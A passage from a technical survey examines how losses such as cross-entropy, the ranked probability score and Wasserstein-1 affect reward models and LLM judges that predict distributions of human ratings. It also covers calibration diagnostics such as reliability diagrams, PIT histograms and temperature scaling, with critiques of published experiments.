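Several other papers combine optimal transport with reward models but don't use it to score a predicted distribution of ratings, so the question of propriety doesn't arise in the same form. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set a margin for each comparison, and the margin is larger when the two responses are similar and the model gives them similar rewards. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* uses it to train a language model so that the distribution of rewards for preferred responses is higher at every quantile than the distribution for rejected ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches a model's scores to the ratings of similar responses and leaves the worst-fitting ratings unmatched. *CleanRM* (2026) aligns rewards learned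 from noisy feedback with a few clean labels. Its appendix proves that if the transport cost falls to zero over the whole population, the predicted rewards have the right distribution for almost every input. The proof requires a positive transport cost between any two different outcomes, and Li and colleagues' two categories worth −1 would violate that condition.

Selecting data can still hide disagreement. Pan and colleagues ran an automatic error detector on public datasets, and it flagged 39% of the Anthropic comparisons and 48% of another large set as possibly noisy. Some of those labels are surely mistakes, but others may record sincere minority opinions. If 30% of people gave a 1 to a kind of joke that the model scores near 4, their ratings would be the farthest from the model's scores, and a rule that matches only 70% of the data would tend to leave them out.

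In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) did measure calibration. They studied models that estimate the chance that a partial solution to a mathematics problem will lead to the right answer. These estimates are often too optimistic. To correct them, the researchers had a language model finish each partial solution several times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then used transport to learn a map from the reward model's internal state to a full distribution over the chance of success. They evaluated the result with the Brier score, the expected calibration error and the quantile loss, and found substantial improvements for reward models that already ranked solutions well. Similar checks would suit a model of human ratings, with held-out ratings in place of right and wrong answers.

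## Experiments that check predictions against individual ratings

The direct way to test a loss is to train the same model with several losses and score each version on held-out labels. Bellemare and colleagues did this in the 2017 paper that proved Wasserstein losses have biased gradients. They compared cross-entropy, Wasserstein-1 and the squared earth mover's distance, which equals the RPS when each item has one label. Their labels were the release years of songs rather than ratings, but years are ordered and each song has only one, so the task resembles preference data with one rater per response.

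### A model too simple to report the truth

They started with a toy problem that had three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 10. The model had a single adjustable number and always gave 1 and 10 the same probability, so it could not report the true distribution and each loss had to settle for something else. Suppose the true probabilities are 60%, 10% and 30%. The best available reports are then:

| Loss | 0 | 1 | 10 | Wasserstein-1 distance from the truth |
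|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1, true distribution known | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Squared earth mover's distance | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Wasserstein-1, one observation at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.10 |

Training with cross-entropy gets the share of 0s exactly right but takes no account of how far away 10 is. Training with the squared distance makes the fit slightly less accurate at 0 and closer at 10. Bellemare and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained the model from ten random starting points. They measured success by the Wasserstein-1 distance from the true distribution, which should have favoured Wasserstein training. But with one observation per step, Wasserstein training ended further from the true distribution than cross-entropy training did, and it also failed with other small samples.

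The song experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It took 90 numbers describing a song and output a probability for every year from 1922 to 2011. After 40 passes through the data, the network trained on the squared distance had the lowest error on the test songs, with a root mean squared error of 8.89 years, about as good as a network trained only to predict the year. It also had the lowest Wasserstein loss, and its log score was only slightly worse than the cross-entropy network's. The network trained on Wasserstein-1 learned slowly and had a much worse log score.

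The Wasserstein network did not score best even on the Wasserstein loss, which it was trained to minimise, so a minimum in the wrong place can't fully explain its results. Training must also have failed to get near that minimum, or reached one that did not carry over to new songs.

Larger batches, with more songs per training step, helped the Wasserstein network somewhat. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that combining similar songs reduced the bias. But each song still had its own loss, and averaging more losses makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average direction. The improvement seems more likely to come from the reduced noise or from taking fewer training steps with larger batches.

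Another experiment repeated the comparison with a model that predicts each pixel's brightness in pictures of faces from the pixels before it. Every pixel has a different context, so the model again gets only one label per context. Wasserstein training failed again. Training with the squared distance gave lower Wasserstein losses than training with cross-entropy, but somewhat worse log scores.

A looser test used image generators that filled in the right half of a face. The generator based on the Wasserstein distance produced almost the same completion every time, while the one based on an extension of the squared distance varied the hairstyles, accessories and backgrounds. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that the Wasserstein distance's bias towards certainty caused this. But each generator learned from a second network that compared its images with real ones, so other differences between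 the two systems could also explain the result.

### Steering judges with individual ratings

In October 2026, Lyu and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the RPS on human ratings. They left the weights of an LLM judge unchanged and trained an add-on with at most 115,000 parameters to correct the judge's internal state at one layer. The add-on takes that state and the judge's original rating scores as input, and outputs a small number of coefficients, usually eight. Each coefficient multiplies a learned direction, and the judge adds the result to its internal state. The remaining layers then produce new probabilities for the ratings.

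They tested it on 14 benchmarks from eight datasets, with four open language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Eleven of the benchmarks have ordered ratings of items such as summaries, conversations and code, and most of these have three raters per item. On these eleven, they trained the add-on with the RPS averaged over each item's individual ratings.

Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, between the report and the histogram of ratings. For the judge Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance over all 14 benchmarks fell from 0.565 to 0.352, while the best method that only adjusts the judge's output reached 0.377. The reports also became better rewards, as the rank correlation between the mean of the report and the mean human rating rose from 0.449 to 0.579 on the ordered benchmarks.

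Lyu and colleagues then replaced the RPS with cross-entropy and trained the add-on again. The table gives average Jensen–Shannon distances on the ordered benchmarks, where lower is better:

| Judge | Cross-entropy | RPS | Benchmarks on which RPS did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.389 | 0.370 | 11 of 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.385 | 10 of 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.387 | 0.367 | 10 of 11 |
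| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.357 | 0.341 | 8 of 9 |

RPS training did better in 39 of the 42 comparisons, significantly so in 30, but almost all of this advantage disappears when the reports are scored on individual ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average RPS was only 0.002 better after RPS training than after cross-entropy training. Four of the eleven differences were significant. RPS training was better for the coherence of summaries and for HelpSteer2, while cross-entropy was better for the overall quality of conversations and for the code comparisons in HelpSteer3. The average advantage was this small even though the test favoured RPS training by using the same score as the training did.

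### How the distance measure favours overconfidence

The two measures disagree partly because the Jensen–Shannon distance is not proper against a small histogram. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes to a question and three of them do answer it:

| Reported share of yes | Expected Jensen–Shannon distance from the histogram | Expected RPS on individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.219 | 0.0925 |
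| 90% (the truth) | 0.200 | 0.0900 |
| 100% | 0.104 | 0.1000 |

Putting all the probability on one rating nearly halves the distance, because 73% of such panels are unanimous. The distance also magnifies small errors. If every rater gives a summary a 5 and the model assigns a 4.5% probability to a 4, the distance is 0.126 but the RPS is only 0.002. Cases like this are common, because about 85% of the ratings for two of the summary benchmark's four qualities are 5s.

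The training targets probably differed too. Lyu and colleagues use the raw ratings for the RPS, but for cross-entropy they use a histogram smoothed towards the overall distribution of ratings in the training data. They do not say whether they kept the smoothing when they tried cross-entropy on ordered ratings, though their description of the settings suggests they did. If so, cross-entropy was minimised by a smoothed version of the true distribution, and the Jensen–Shannon distance penalises that kind of smoothing heavily. The gap in the first table could then come from the smoothing and have little to do with the order of the ratings.

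Their results on benchmarks without ordered categories fit this explanation. The main version used cross-entropy on smoothed histograms for these benchmarks, and they also tried the Brier score on individual labels. The Brier version had a lower Jensen–Shannon distance on all three benchmarks, even though there was no category order that could give it an advantage. When scored on individual labels, it was better on only one of them. It reduced the distance by only 0.004 on ChaosNLI, where 100 test raters per item make the distance nearly proper, but by 0.025 on a set of sentences with five raters each.

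*Dirichlet calibration*, which applies one fitted formula to the judge's output, is trained with the log score on individual ratings. The add-on beat it on 12 of 14 benchmarks by the RPS or Brier score, but lost on 8 of 14 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to the log score. This is weak evidence that each method does best on the kind of score it was trained with, because the methods differ in more than their losses.

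These experiments are good evidence that training with either the RPS or cross-entropy can greatly improve an untrained judge's reports, but they do not show that the RPS makes those reports more honest than cross-entropy does. A fairer test would use raw ratings to train with each loss, then evaluate both resulting judges on held-out ratings with the log score and the RPS.

### Training on histograms, with extra terms

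Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, changed the judge's own weights to match histograms of human judgments. The work later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*. With the settings they preferred, the loss is

0.8 × KL(h‖p) + 0.2 × (−log p_M),

where h is the histogram, p is the report and M is the most common label in the histogram. The divergence has the histogram first, so it equals cross-entropy minus a constant and is strictly proper.

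Chen and colleagues added the second term to stabilise training, but it changes which report minimises the loss. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the whole loss acts like cross-entropy against a target that is 80% histogram and 20% majority label. With many raters, the best report for the split response changes from (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40) to (0.24, 0.08, 0.04, 0.12, 0.52), and its mean rises from 3.25 to 3.60.

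To reduce overfitting to small panels, a short search before each update moves the histogram by up to 0.25 in straight-line distance, in the direction that increases its divergence from the report. The judge then learns from the altered histogram. If every rater answered yes to a yes-or-no question and the search always found the worst case, the divergence term alone would be lowest for a report of about 93% yes, so the procedure works somewhat like label smoothing. The majority term sharpens reports and the search flattens them, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel.

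The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions from the test histograms, where lower is better. SNLI and MNLI have judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, SummEval has ratings of summaries, and MT-Bench has comparisons of chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Untrained judge | Trained on majority labels | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
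| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The judge's top choice matched the most common human label about equally often in the last two columns. On MNLI, it matched on 89.2% of items with majority labels and 89.0% with the full method. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the threefold difference in divergence.

Chen and colleagues removed the parts of the loss one at a time on MNLI and SummEval. For Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the histogram term raised the divergence from 0.23 to 0.78 on MNLI and from 0.52 to 0.75 on SummEval, no better than training on majority labels. Leaving out the search raised it to 0.25 and 0.64. Leaving out the majority term made almost no difference for this judge but raised the divergence of a Llama judge by 0.07 on both datasets.

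KL divergence is a better measure of honesty than the Jensen–Shannon distance because it ranks models in the same order as the log score, but it doesn't fall to zero for a perfect model. If 80% of people would give one answer and 20% the other, a model that reports exactly those shares still has an expected divergence of about 0.12 nats from the ratings of a five-person panel.

For SummEval, Chen and colleagues used ratings from both experts and crowd workers. Lyu and colleagues later found that all five crowd ratings were identical in 807 of 1,600 records, and that the crowd workers' mean ratings were almost unrelated to the experts'. A judge that closely matched histograms of these ratings would partly be matching bad data.

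Chen and colleagues also randomly perturbed the test histograms to check robustness. Under the strongest perturbation, the divergence on SummEval rose by 0.087 for the full method, 0.096 for the method without the search, and 0.093 for training on majority labels. The search lowered the divergence throughout but hardly changed its sensitivity to the perturbation.

Lyu and colleagues reimplemented the method and ran it on their 14 benchmarks, using only the expert ratings for SummEval. The reimplementation had a lower average Jensen–Shannon distance than their add-on, 0.338 against 0.352, and did better on individual ratings on 13 benchmarks in the run they analysed most closely. On HelpSteer2, it lowered the RPS from 0.641 to 0.616, more than twice the difference between training the add-on with RPS and with cross-entropy. It has about 88 times as many trained parameters as the add-on, and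 its loss isn't strictly proper, so the extra capacity evidently made up for a modest bias in the target.

### Judges that write down a probability

Most rating data have one label per item, so it matters whether a judge model can learn from single labels what share of people prefer each response. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues trained judges to state the probability that a random person would prefer the second of two responses. They trained some judges on ten labels per pair and others on one.

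When each pair had ten labels, the judge was trained with ordinary supervised learning to write the share of labels that favoured the second response, using cross-entropy on each token. That loss is strictly proper for the text, but it doesn't account for 0.7 being closer to 0.8 than to 0.1. Suppose 40% of similar pairs have a share of 1.0, and 20% each have 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A judge that writes the most probable number would write 1.0, although the average share is 0.76.

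With one label, the judge was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer it wrote. If p is the written probability and y is 1 when the label favours the second response and 0 otherwise, the Brier reward is 1 − (p − y)². An answer without a readable number gets 0. The log reward is log p when y is 1 and log(1 − p) when y is 0, and an unreadable answer gets log 0.001.

Li and colleagues prove that the true share earns the highest Brier reward, assuming the judge can produce any number for any pair. Under that assumption, unreadable or varying answers only lower the reward. If 55% of people prefer the second response, always writing 0.55 earns 0.7525 on average, while writing 0.35 half the time and 0.75 the other half earns 0.7125.

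Li and colleagues *clip* p before computing the log reward, treating values below 0.001 as 0.001 and values above 0.999 as 0.999. This limits the penalty to about 6.9 nats. It also makes the rule proper but not strictly proper, because a judge gets the same reward for writing 0.999 as for writing 1. The distortion affects only splits more lopsided than 999 to 1, so it hardly matters for most preferences, though it could hide a very rare objection. They did not test the log reward without clipping, so the effect of clipping on training is unknown.

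The table gives the mean squared error against the share of ten test labels, and the expected calibration error. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, squared error | Gemma-2-9B, calibration error | Qwen-2.5-7B, squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge's token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Untrained judge, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
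| Supervised, ten labels | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Supervised, ten labels, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Brier reward, one label | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Clipped log reward, one label | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both judges. Li and colleagues attribute its lead over the log reward to the log reward's large penalties, which can make training unstable. That is plausible, but the Brier reward also optimises squared error, and they do not report log scores. For Gemma-2-9B, simple temperature scaling had the second-lowest squared error, after the Brier reward, and the lowest calibration error in the table.

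The errors are still large. Noise in ten labels explains at most 0.025 of the squared error, so the best judge's stated shares must have had a root-mean-square error of at least 23 percentage points.

The calibration errors are a poor measure of honesty because Li and colleagues computed them against the majority label and left out ties. If 70% of people prefer the second response in every pair, a judge that honestly reports 0.7 has a calibration error of 0.30, while one that always reports 1 has an error of zero.

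Another check in the paper needs no human labels. If the judge is given the same two responses in the opposite order, its two probabilities should add up to one. When the untrained Qwen judge was asked for a probability without reasoning, the sum was off by 0.35 on average. After training with the Brier reward, it was off by 0.10. This is a real improvement, because if two probabilities don't add up to one, at least one of them must be wrong. However, a judge could pass this test and still report the wrong share.

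Simulated raters produced the labels used in training and in the table. Li and colleagues also tested against human judgments, but they did not compare predicted distributions with the distribution of those judgments. On pairs with three human raters each, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority label 73% of the time. In a comparison of two chatbots on 900 prompts, one chatbot's win rate was 43.4% in human votes, and the closest prediction from a trained judge was 36.6%. Errors on individual prompts can cancel out in this average.

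The most useful result for planning data collection is that, with the same total number of labels, the Brier reward worked better on 50,000 pairs with one label each than on 5,000 pairs with ten. Spreading labels over more items can be the better choice with a strictly proper rule, but one label per item would be the worst choice with Wasserstein-1.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tests that prediction on human ratings. Bellemare and colleagues compared all three losses, but on songs with one label each. Lyu and colleagues used human ratings but no transport loss, and they did not vary the number of raters. A test would need to train the same reward model on human ratings with each of cross-entropy, the RPS and Wasserstein-1, and vary the number of ratings per item. A brief search found no such study from 2025 or 2026.

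Some recent work comes close. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) develops reward models for ordered feedback, using a likelihood loss and a loss that sums violations of every threshold on the scale. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on four levels of user feedback with an ordinal loss and takes the expected level as the reward. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) adds the RPS to cross-entropy when training a judge, but it uses one correct level per item and doesn't test either loss alone.

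The experiment would need many ratings for each training item, so that researchers could draw random subsets of 1, 3, 5 and 10. The DIVE image dataset, with about 32 ratings per item, would suit this better than ChaosNLI, whose categories have no order. For text, researchers could use the individual HelpSteer2 ratings to run a smaller version that compares one rating with three. A few ratings per test item would be enough, because a strictly proper score on individual ratings is fair with any number of them, and having fewer only makes the result noisier.

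The theory predicts how large the effect should be. If the model learned the best report for the split response exactly, Wasserstein-1 computed against the histogram would give these results:

| Ratings per training item | Best report | Excess RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.61 |
| 3 | (0.33, 0, 0, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.024 |
| 5 | (0.20, 0.20, 0, 0.20, 0.40) | 0.013 |
| 10 | (0.30, 0.10, 0, 0.20, 0.40) | 0.0025 |

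Cross-entropy and the RPS would have no excess in any row. With one rating, the predicted damage is far larger than any difference Lyu and colleagues measured between losses. With ten ratings, it is about as small as the average difference they found, so the RPS alone might miss it. The log score would be more sensitive, because the best report still gives a 3 no probability. It would also help to count how often each model gives almost no probability to a rating that at least 5% of raters chose.

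Real models would not follow the table exactly. A model pools items that it represents similarly, and minimizing Wasserstein-1 pushes its prediction toward the median of their cumulative shares, which could hide either more or less disagreement than the table suggests. The three versions would need the same raw, unsmoothed ratings and separately tuned learning rates, since their gradients differ so much in size. Researchers should also run the experiment twice, once with a fixed number of items and once with a fixed total number of ratings. The first run would isolate the bias in the loss, and the second would show whether a developer with a limited budget should pay for more raters or more responses.

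## Calibration checks on trained reward models and judges

A developer can test a trained model for dishonest distributions without retraining it, as long as some individual ratings were held out of training. Suppose half of the test responses divide raters like the split response, with true shares of (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40), and half are like the bland response, which 75% of raters would give a 3 and 25% a 4. A model that minimized Wasserstein-1 on single ratings would put all its probability on each response's median rating, which is 4 for the split responses and 3 for the bland ones.

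The quickest check compares the model's average report with the overall frequency of each rating. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) makes this comparison for translations graded from 0 to 6 and finds that LLM judges, unlike people, mostly use the highest ratings. In the test set above, the Wasserstein model never predicts a 1, 2 or 5, although those make up 40% of the raters' scores.

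### A reliability diagram for each threshold

A reliability diagram plots how often events happen against the probability the model gave them. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal, so events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time.

A five-point rating scale needs four reliability diagrams, one for each threshold. For "3 or lower", the developer adds up the model's probabilities for 1, 2 and 3, and codes each held-out rating as 1 if it is 3 or lower and 0 otherwise. The developer then estimates the observed frequency at each reported probability. Many people group the reported probabilities into bins, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead use isotonic regression, which sorts the outcomes by reported probability and averages neighbouring ones wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the reported probability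 rises.

The Wasserstein model's diagrams have points only at the two ends:

| Question | Reported probability | Responses | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rating 1? | 0 | all | 0.15 |
| Is it 2 or lower? | 0 | all | 0.20 |
| Is it 3 or lower? | 0 | split | 0.45 |
| Is it 3 or lower? | 1 | bland | 0.75 |
| Is it 4 or lower? | 1 | all | 0.80 |

Any model at this minimum would show a similar pattern. It reports a probability of 0 when fewer than half the raters are at or below the threshold and 1 when more than half are, so its reports are always on the correct side of one half but nearly always too extreme.

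### The probability integral transform

A single plot of the *probability integral transform* (PIT) can also check calibration across the whole rating scale. The PIT gives the position of each observed rating within the model's reported distribution. According to *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019), the most widely used criterion of calibration requires these positions to be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

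Ratings come in steps, so each one covers an interval instead of a point. If the rating is y, the position is

Z = P_{y−1} + V(P_y − P_{y−1}),

where P_y is the reported cumulative probability, P₀ is 0 and V is a random number between 0 and 1. Under an honest report for the split response, a rating of 4 lands somewhere between 0.45 and 0.60. That interval has a width of 0.15, and 15% of ratings fall in it. The same match holds for the other four ratings, so the histogram of positions is flat. To avoid the noise from V, a developer can spread each rating's weight evenly over its interval.

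When the Wasserstein model is certain of a 4, every lower rating gets a value of exactly 0 and every 5 gets exactly 1. In a ten-bar histogram of the whole test set, the first bar holds 27% of the ratings, the last holds 37%, and each of the others holds 4.5%. This U shape is the usual sign of overconfidence. Reports that are too spread out produce a hump in the middle.

### Calibrated overall, wrong about every response

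A model that ignores the responses and always reports the overall frequencies, (0.15, 0.05, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20), has points exactly on the diagonal in all four reliability diagrams and a flat PIT histogram. But it predicts that 40% of raters will give a split response a 3, when only 5% would, and that 15% will give a bland response a 1, when none would.

The PIT histogram is flat only because two errors cancel. The contested responses alone would produce a U-shaped histogram, and the bland ones would produce a hump-shaped one. A developer can sometimes expose such errors by drawing separate diagrams for categories such as jokes and factual answers, but only if the grouping happens to separate the contested responses from the rest.

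A proper score does notice the difference, and Dimitriadis and colleagues split it into three parts:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To compute them, the developer replaces each reported probability with the height of the reliability curve at that point and scores the corrected reports. Miscalibration is the improvement from this correction. Uncertainty is the score of a model that always reports the overall frequencies, and discrimination is how much better the corrected reports do than that. Adding up the parts over the four thresholds splits the RPS:

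| Model | Mean RPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.6875 |
| Overall frequencies for every response | 0.6875 | 0 | 0 | 0.6875 |
| Wasserstein-1 on single ratings | 0.90 | 0.235 | 0.0225 | 0.6875 |

The Wasserstein model does worse than the model that ignores the responses. Correcting the Wasserstein model would lower its score only to 0.665, because it reports the same probability for both kinds of response at three of the four thresholds.

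*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to split the score that corrects the whole distribution at once and tests a stronger form of calibration. In this example, it would give a miscalibration of 0.275 and a discrimination of 0.0625, because the two reports differ at the third threshold and the method can use that difference to correct the fourth. With few test ratings, both methods will measure some miscalibration even in an honest model. Simulating ratings from the model's own reports shows how much to expect by chance.

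Sometimes a developer cares about one decision, such as sending a response for review if more than 20% of people would give it a 1. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot a *Murphy curve*, which shows the average loss from these decisions at every possible cutoff. If one model's curve is lower than another's everywhere, that model is better under every proper score for the yes-or-no question of whether a person would give a 1. Under the 20% rule, the Wasserstein model would never send a split response for review, although 30% of people would give it a 1.

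### Why the majority label misleads

Developers more often report the expected calibration error, usually counting the model's top answer as correct if it matches the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that measuring calibration against the majority label makes no theoretical sense when people disagree, and demonstrates the problem on ChaosNLI.

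Under this measure, an honest report for the split response looks underconfident by 60 percentage points, because it assigns only 40% probability to a 5, while a large panel's majority label is always 5. A report that was certain of a 5 would have zero calibration error.

Instead of this measure, Baan and colleagues compare the report with human judgments on each item, using the share of people who chose each category, the ranking of the categories and the entropy, which measures how spread out the judgments are. The measures work best together. For example, the model that always reports the overall frequencies has an entropy of 1.44 nats, close to the split response's 1.39, but it ranks category 3 first, while people rank it last.

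*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends cross-entropy and similar measures for the same reason, and notes that most papers on learning from disagreement still tested their methods against a single label. Item-by-item distances have since become more common. For example, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance to show that every model it tested matches human judgments less closely when the premise is a picture than when it is text.

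Tao and colleagues still compute calibration error, but they draw the "correct" label at random from the raters' labels. An honest model that gives its top answer, a 5, a probability of 40% is then right 40% of the time. This version still checks only the top answer, so a model could pass it and put all the remaining probability on the wrong labels.

### The floor set by few raters

Every distance between a report and a histogram includes some noise from the raters. Suppose m independent people rate an item. The observed share hᵢ of rating i has mean qᵢ and variance qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/m, so the expected squared distance from report p is

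Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² + (1 − Σ qᵢ²)/m.

The first term is zero for a perfect model, but the second remains and sets a floor on the average error. For the split response, the squared shares add up to 0.285, so the floor is 0.715/m, or 0.238 with three raters, 0.143 with five and 0.007 with 100. For the bland response, the floor with three raters is only 0.125. With three raters, an average error of 0.24 would therefore match a perfect model's on a test set of split responses but be nearly twice the floor on a set of bland ones.

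The true shares are unknown, but the histograms provide an unbiased estimate of the floor, (1 − Σ hᵢ²)/(m − 1). If three raters give 1, 5 and 5, the estimate is 0.222. A developer can average these estimates over many items and subtract the result from the model's average squared error. Each item needs at least two independent ratings.

The floor also lets us express a model's accuracy as a number of human raters. The overall frequencies are a poor report for the split response, with a squared distance of 0.19 from the truth, but they are still closer than a histogram of three raters, which averages 0.238. It takes four raters to do better on average. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for panels of LLM judges, using 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI tasks.

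Other distances have floors too. The average total variation between an honest report for the split response and a three-rater histogram is 0.43. Entropy is worse because three ratings can't have an entropy above 1.10 nats, so an honest report with an entropy of 1.39 nats always looks too uncertain. Baan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a dataset with 100 raters per item.

Any published distance from a histogram should come with the number of raters and an estimate of the floor. Scoring individual ratings with a strictly proper rule is safer still. This score also has a floor, 0.715 for the Brier score or 0.9375 for the RPS, but the floor doesn't depend on the number of raters, and no false report can beat it on average.

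### Audits of classifiers

Tao and colleagues tested corrections that adjust a trained model's output. The most common is *temperature scaling*, which divides the scores by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the reported distribution, and a T below 1 sharpens it.

In the first example, which was artificial, raters split 70 to 30 on one cluster of items and agreed on the rest. Fitting temperature scaling to majority labels gave a T of 0.62, which made the model more confident. The calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against randomly drawn labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

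The real tests used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 judgments per photograph of what it shows, and ChaosNLI. Tao and colleagues fitted each correction on half of the items and tested it on the rest. The table gives the calibration error against randomly drawn labels, in per cent:

| Correction and the labels used to fit it | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 |
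|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Dirichlet, majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature, smoothed majority labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |
| Temperature, one random rating per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Temperature, all ratings | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Dirichlet, all ratings | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |

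The choice of labels mattered more than the calibration method. Dirichlet calibration is much more flexible than temperature scaling, but with majority labels it did slightly worse on all four models. Smoothed majority labels worked surprisingly well. Tao and colleagues set the amount of smoothing to match the average probability that the model assigned to labels other than the majority label. They report similar patterns on two sets of medical images, though the disagreement there was synthetic.

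A low calibration error did not guarantee good reports. One correction, which adjusts only the confidence in the top answer, gave ResNet-50 the lowest calibration error, 0.72%, but its Brier score of 0.115 was worse than the 0.112 from temperature scaling on majority labels. Errors on individual items can also cancel out in the calibration error. On ChaosNLI, after temperature scaling on majority labels, confidence in the top answer differed from the share of people who chose it by an average of 19 to 25 percentage points, about twice the calibration error.

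Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured what majority labels cost in Brier score. The audit covered three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another directly to the raters' histograms. For ChaosNLI, the squared distances from the histograms were:

| Model | Items from SNLI, majority → histogram temperature | Items from MNLI, majority → histogram temperature |
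|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.184 → 0.140 | 0.302 → 0.169 |
| BERT-base | 0.206 → 0.156 | 0.284 → 0.165 |
| BERT-large | 0.318 → 0.265 | 0.232 → 0.158 |

With three categories and 100 raters, the floor is at most 0.007, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from the models. On CIFAR-10H, where people rarely disagree, the improvement was only 0.002 to 0.003. In all nine cases, the temperature fitted to the histograms was higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48.

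Calibration error against majority labels can be misleading. For DistilBERT on SNLI items, switching to the histogram temperature brought the reported distributions closer to people's judgments but raised this error from 0.091 to 0.130.

Dogah's gaps probably overstate the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items, and Nie and colleagues had chosen many of the ChaosNLI items because people disagreed about them. Dogah also fitted one temperature with the log score and the other with the Brier score, which was also the test metric. Tao and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they fitted every correction on the same items. The evidence that the gaps grow with model size is even weaker. On the SNLI items, BERT-large was right only 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the much smaller DistilBERT, and on the MNLI items the largest model had the smallest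 gap.

The Brier scores in the two audits are not comparable. Tao and colleagues describe theirs as distances from the histogram, but their values on ChaosNLI, 0.51 to 0.74, look more like averages over individual labels, which include the raters' disagreement.

### Which corrections can change the shape

Temperature scaling changes how sharp a report is but not the order of its categories, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out. Suppose a model reports (0.07, 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.23) for the split response, which is close to the best report under one of the Sinkhorn losses. A rating of 1 has the lowest probability, so no positive temperature can raise it above 20%, although 30% of people would choose it. A rating of 4 also remains the most likely.

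Platt scaling gives each category's score its own multiplier and constant, so it can change the order of the categories. Dirichlet calibration computes each new score from all the old ones, which takes 30 parameters for five ratings. It can create two peaks by moving probability from 4 to 1 and 5. Isotonic regression can also change the distribution's shape when the developer fits a separate curve for each category. Dogah also tried this, and majority labels did at least as much harm on ChaosNLI as they did with temperature scaling.

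All of these corrections change identical reports in the same way. The Wasserstein model puts all its probability on a 4 both for a response that splits raters and for one that everybody would give a 4. If the two are equally common, the best correction turns both reports into (0.15, 0.05, 0.025, 0.575, 0.20), which is calibrated but wrong for both. A real softmax might retain small differences that a correction could use. If it doesn't, the developer needs information that the report doesn't contain, such as the internal state that Lyu and colleagues' steering method reads.

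NAPHA, which Steindl and colleagues published in 2026, is a correction designed for LLM judges. It fits the judge's output to the distribution of human labels and takes the entropy into account. Lyu and colleagues compared it with other corrections on their 14 benchmarks, most of which have three raters per item. The table gives Jensen–Shannon distances for the judge Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is better:

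| Correction | Average of 14 benchmarks | Consistency of summaries | HelpSteer2 | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.772 | 0.542 | 0.371 |
| Temperature, fitted to human distributions | 0.476 | 0.622 | 0.469 | 0.220 |
| NAPHA | 0.449 | 0.539 | 0.455 | 0.227 |
| NAPHA on log-probabilities | 0.396 | 0.270 | 0.450 | 0.221 |
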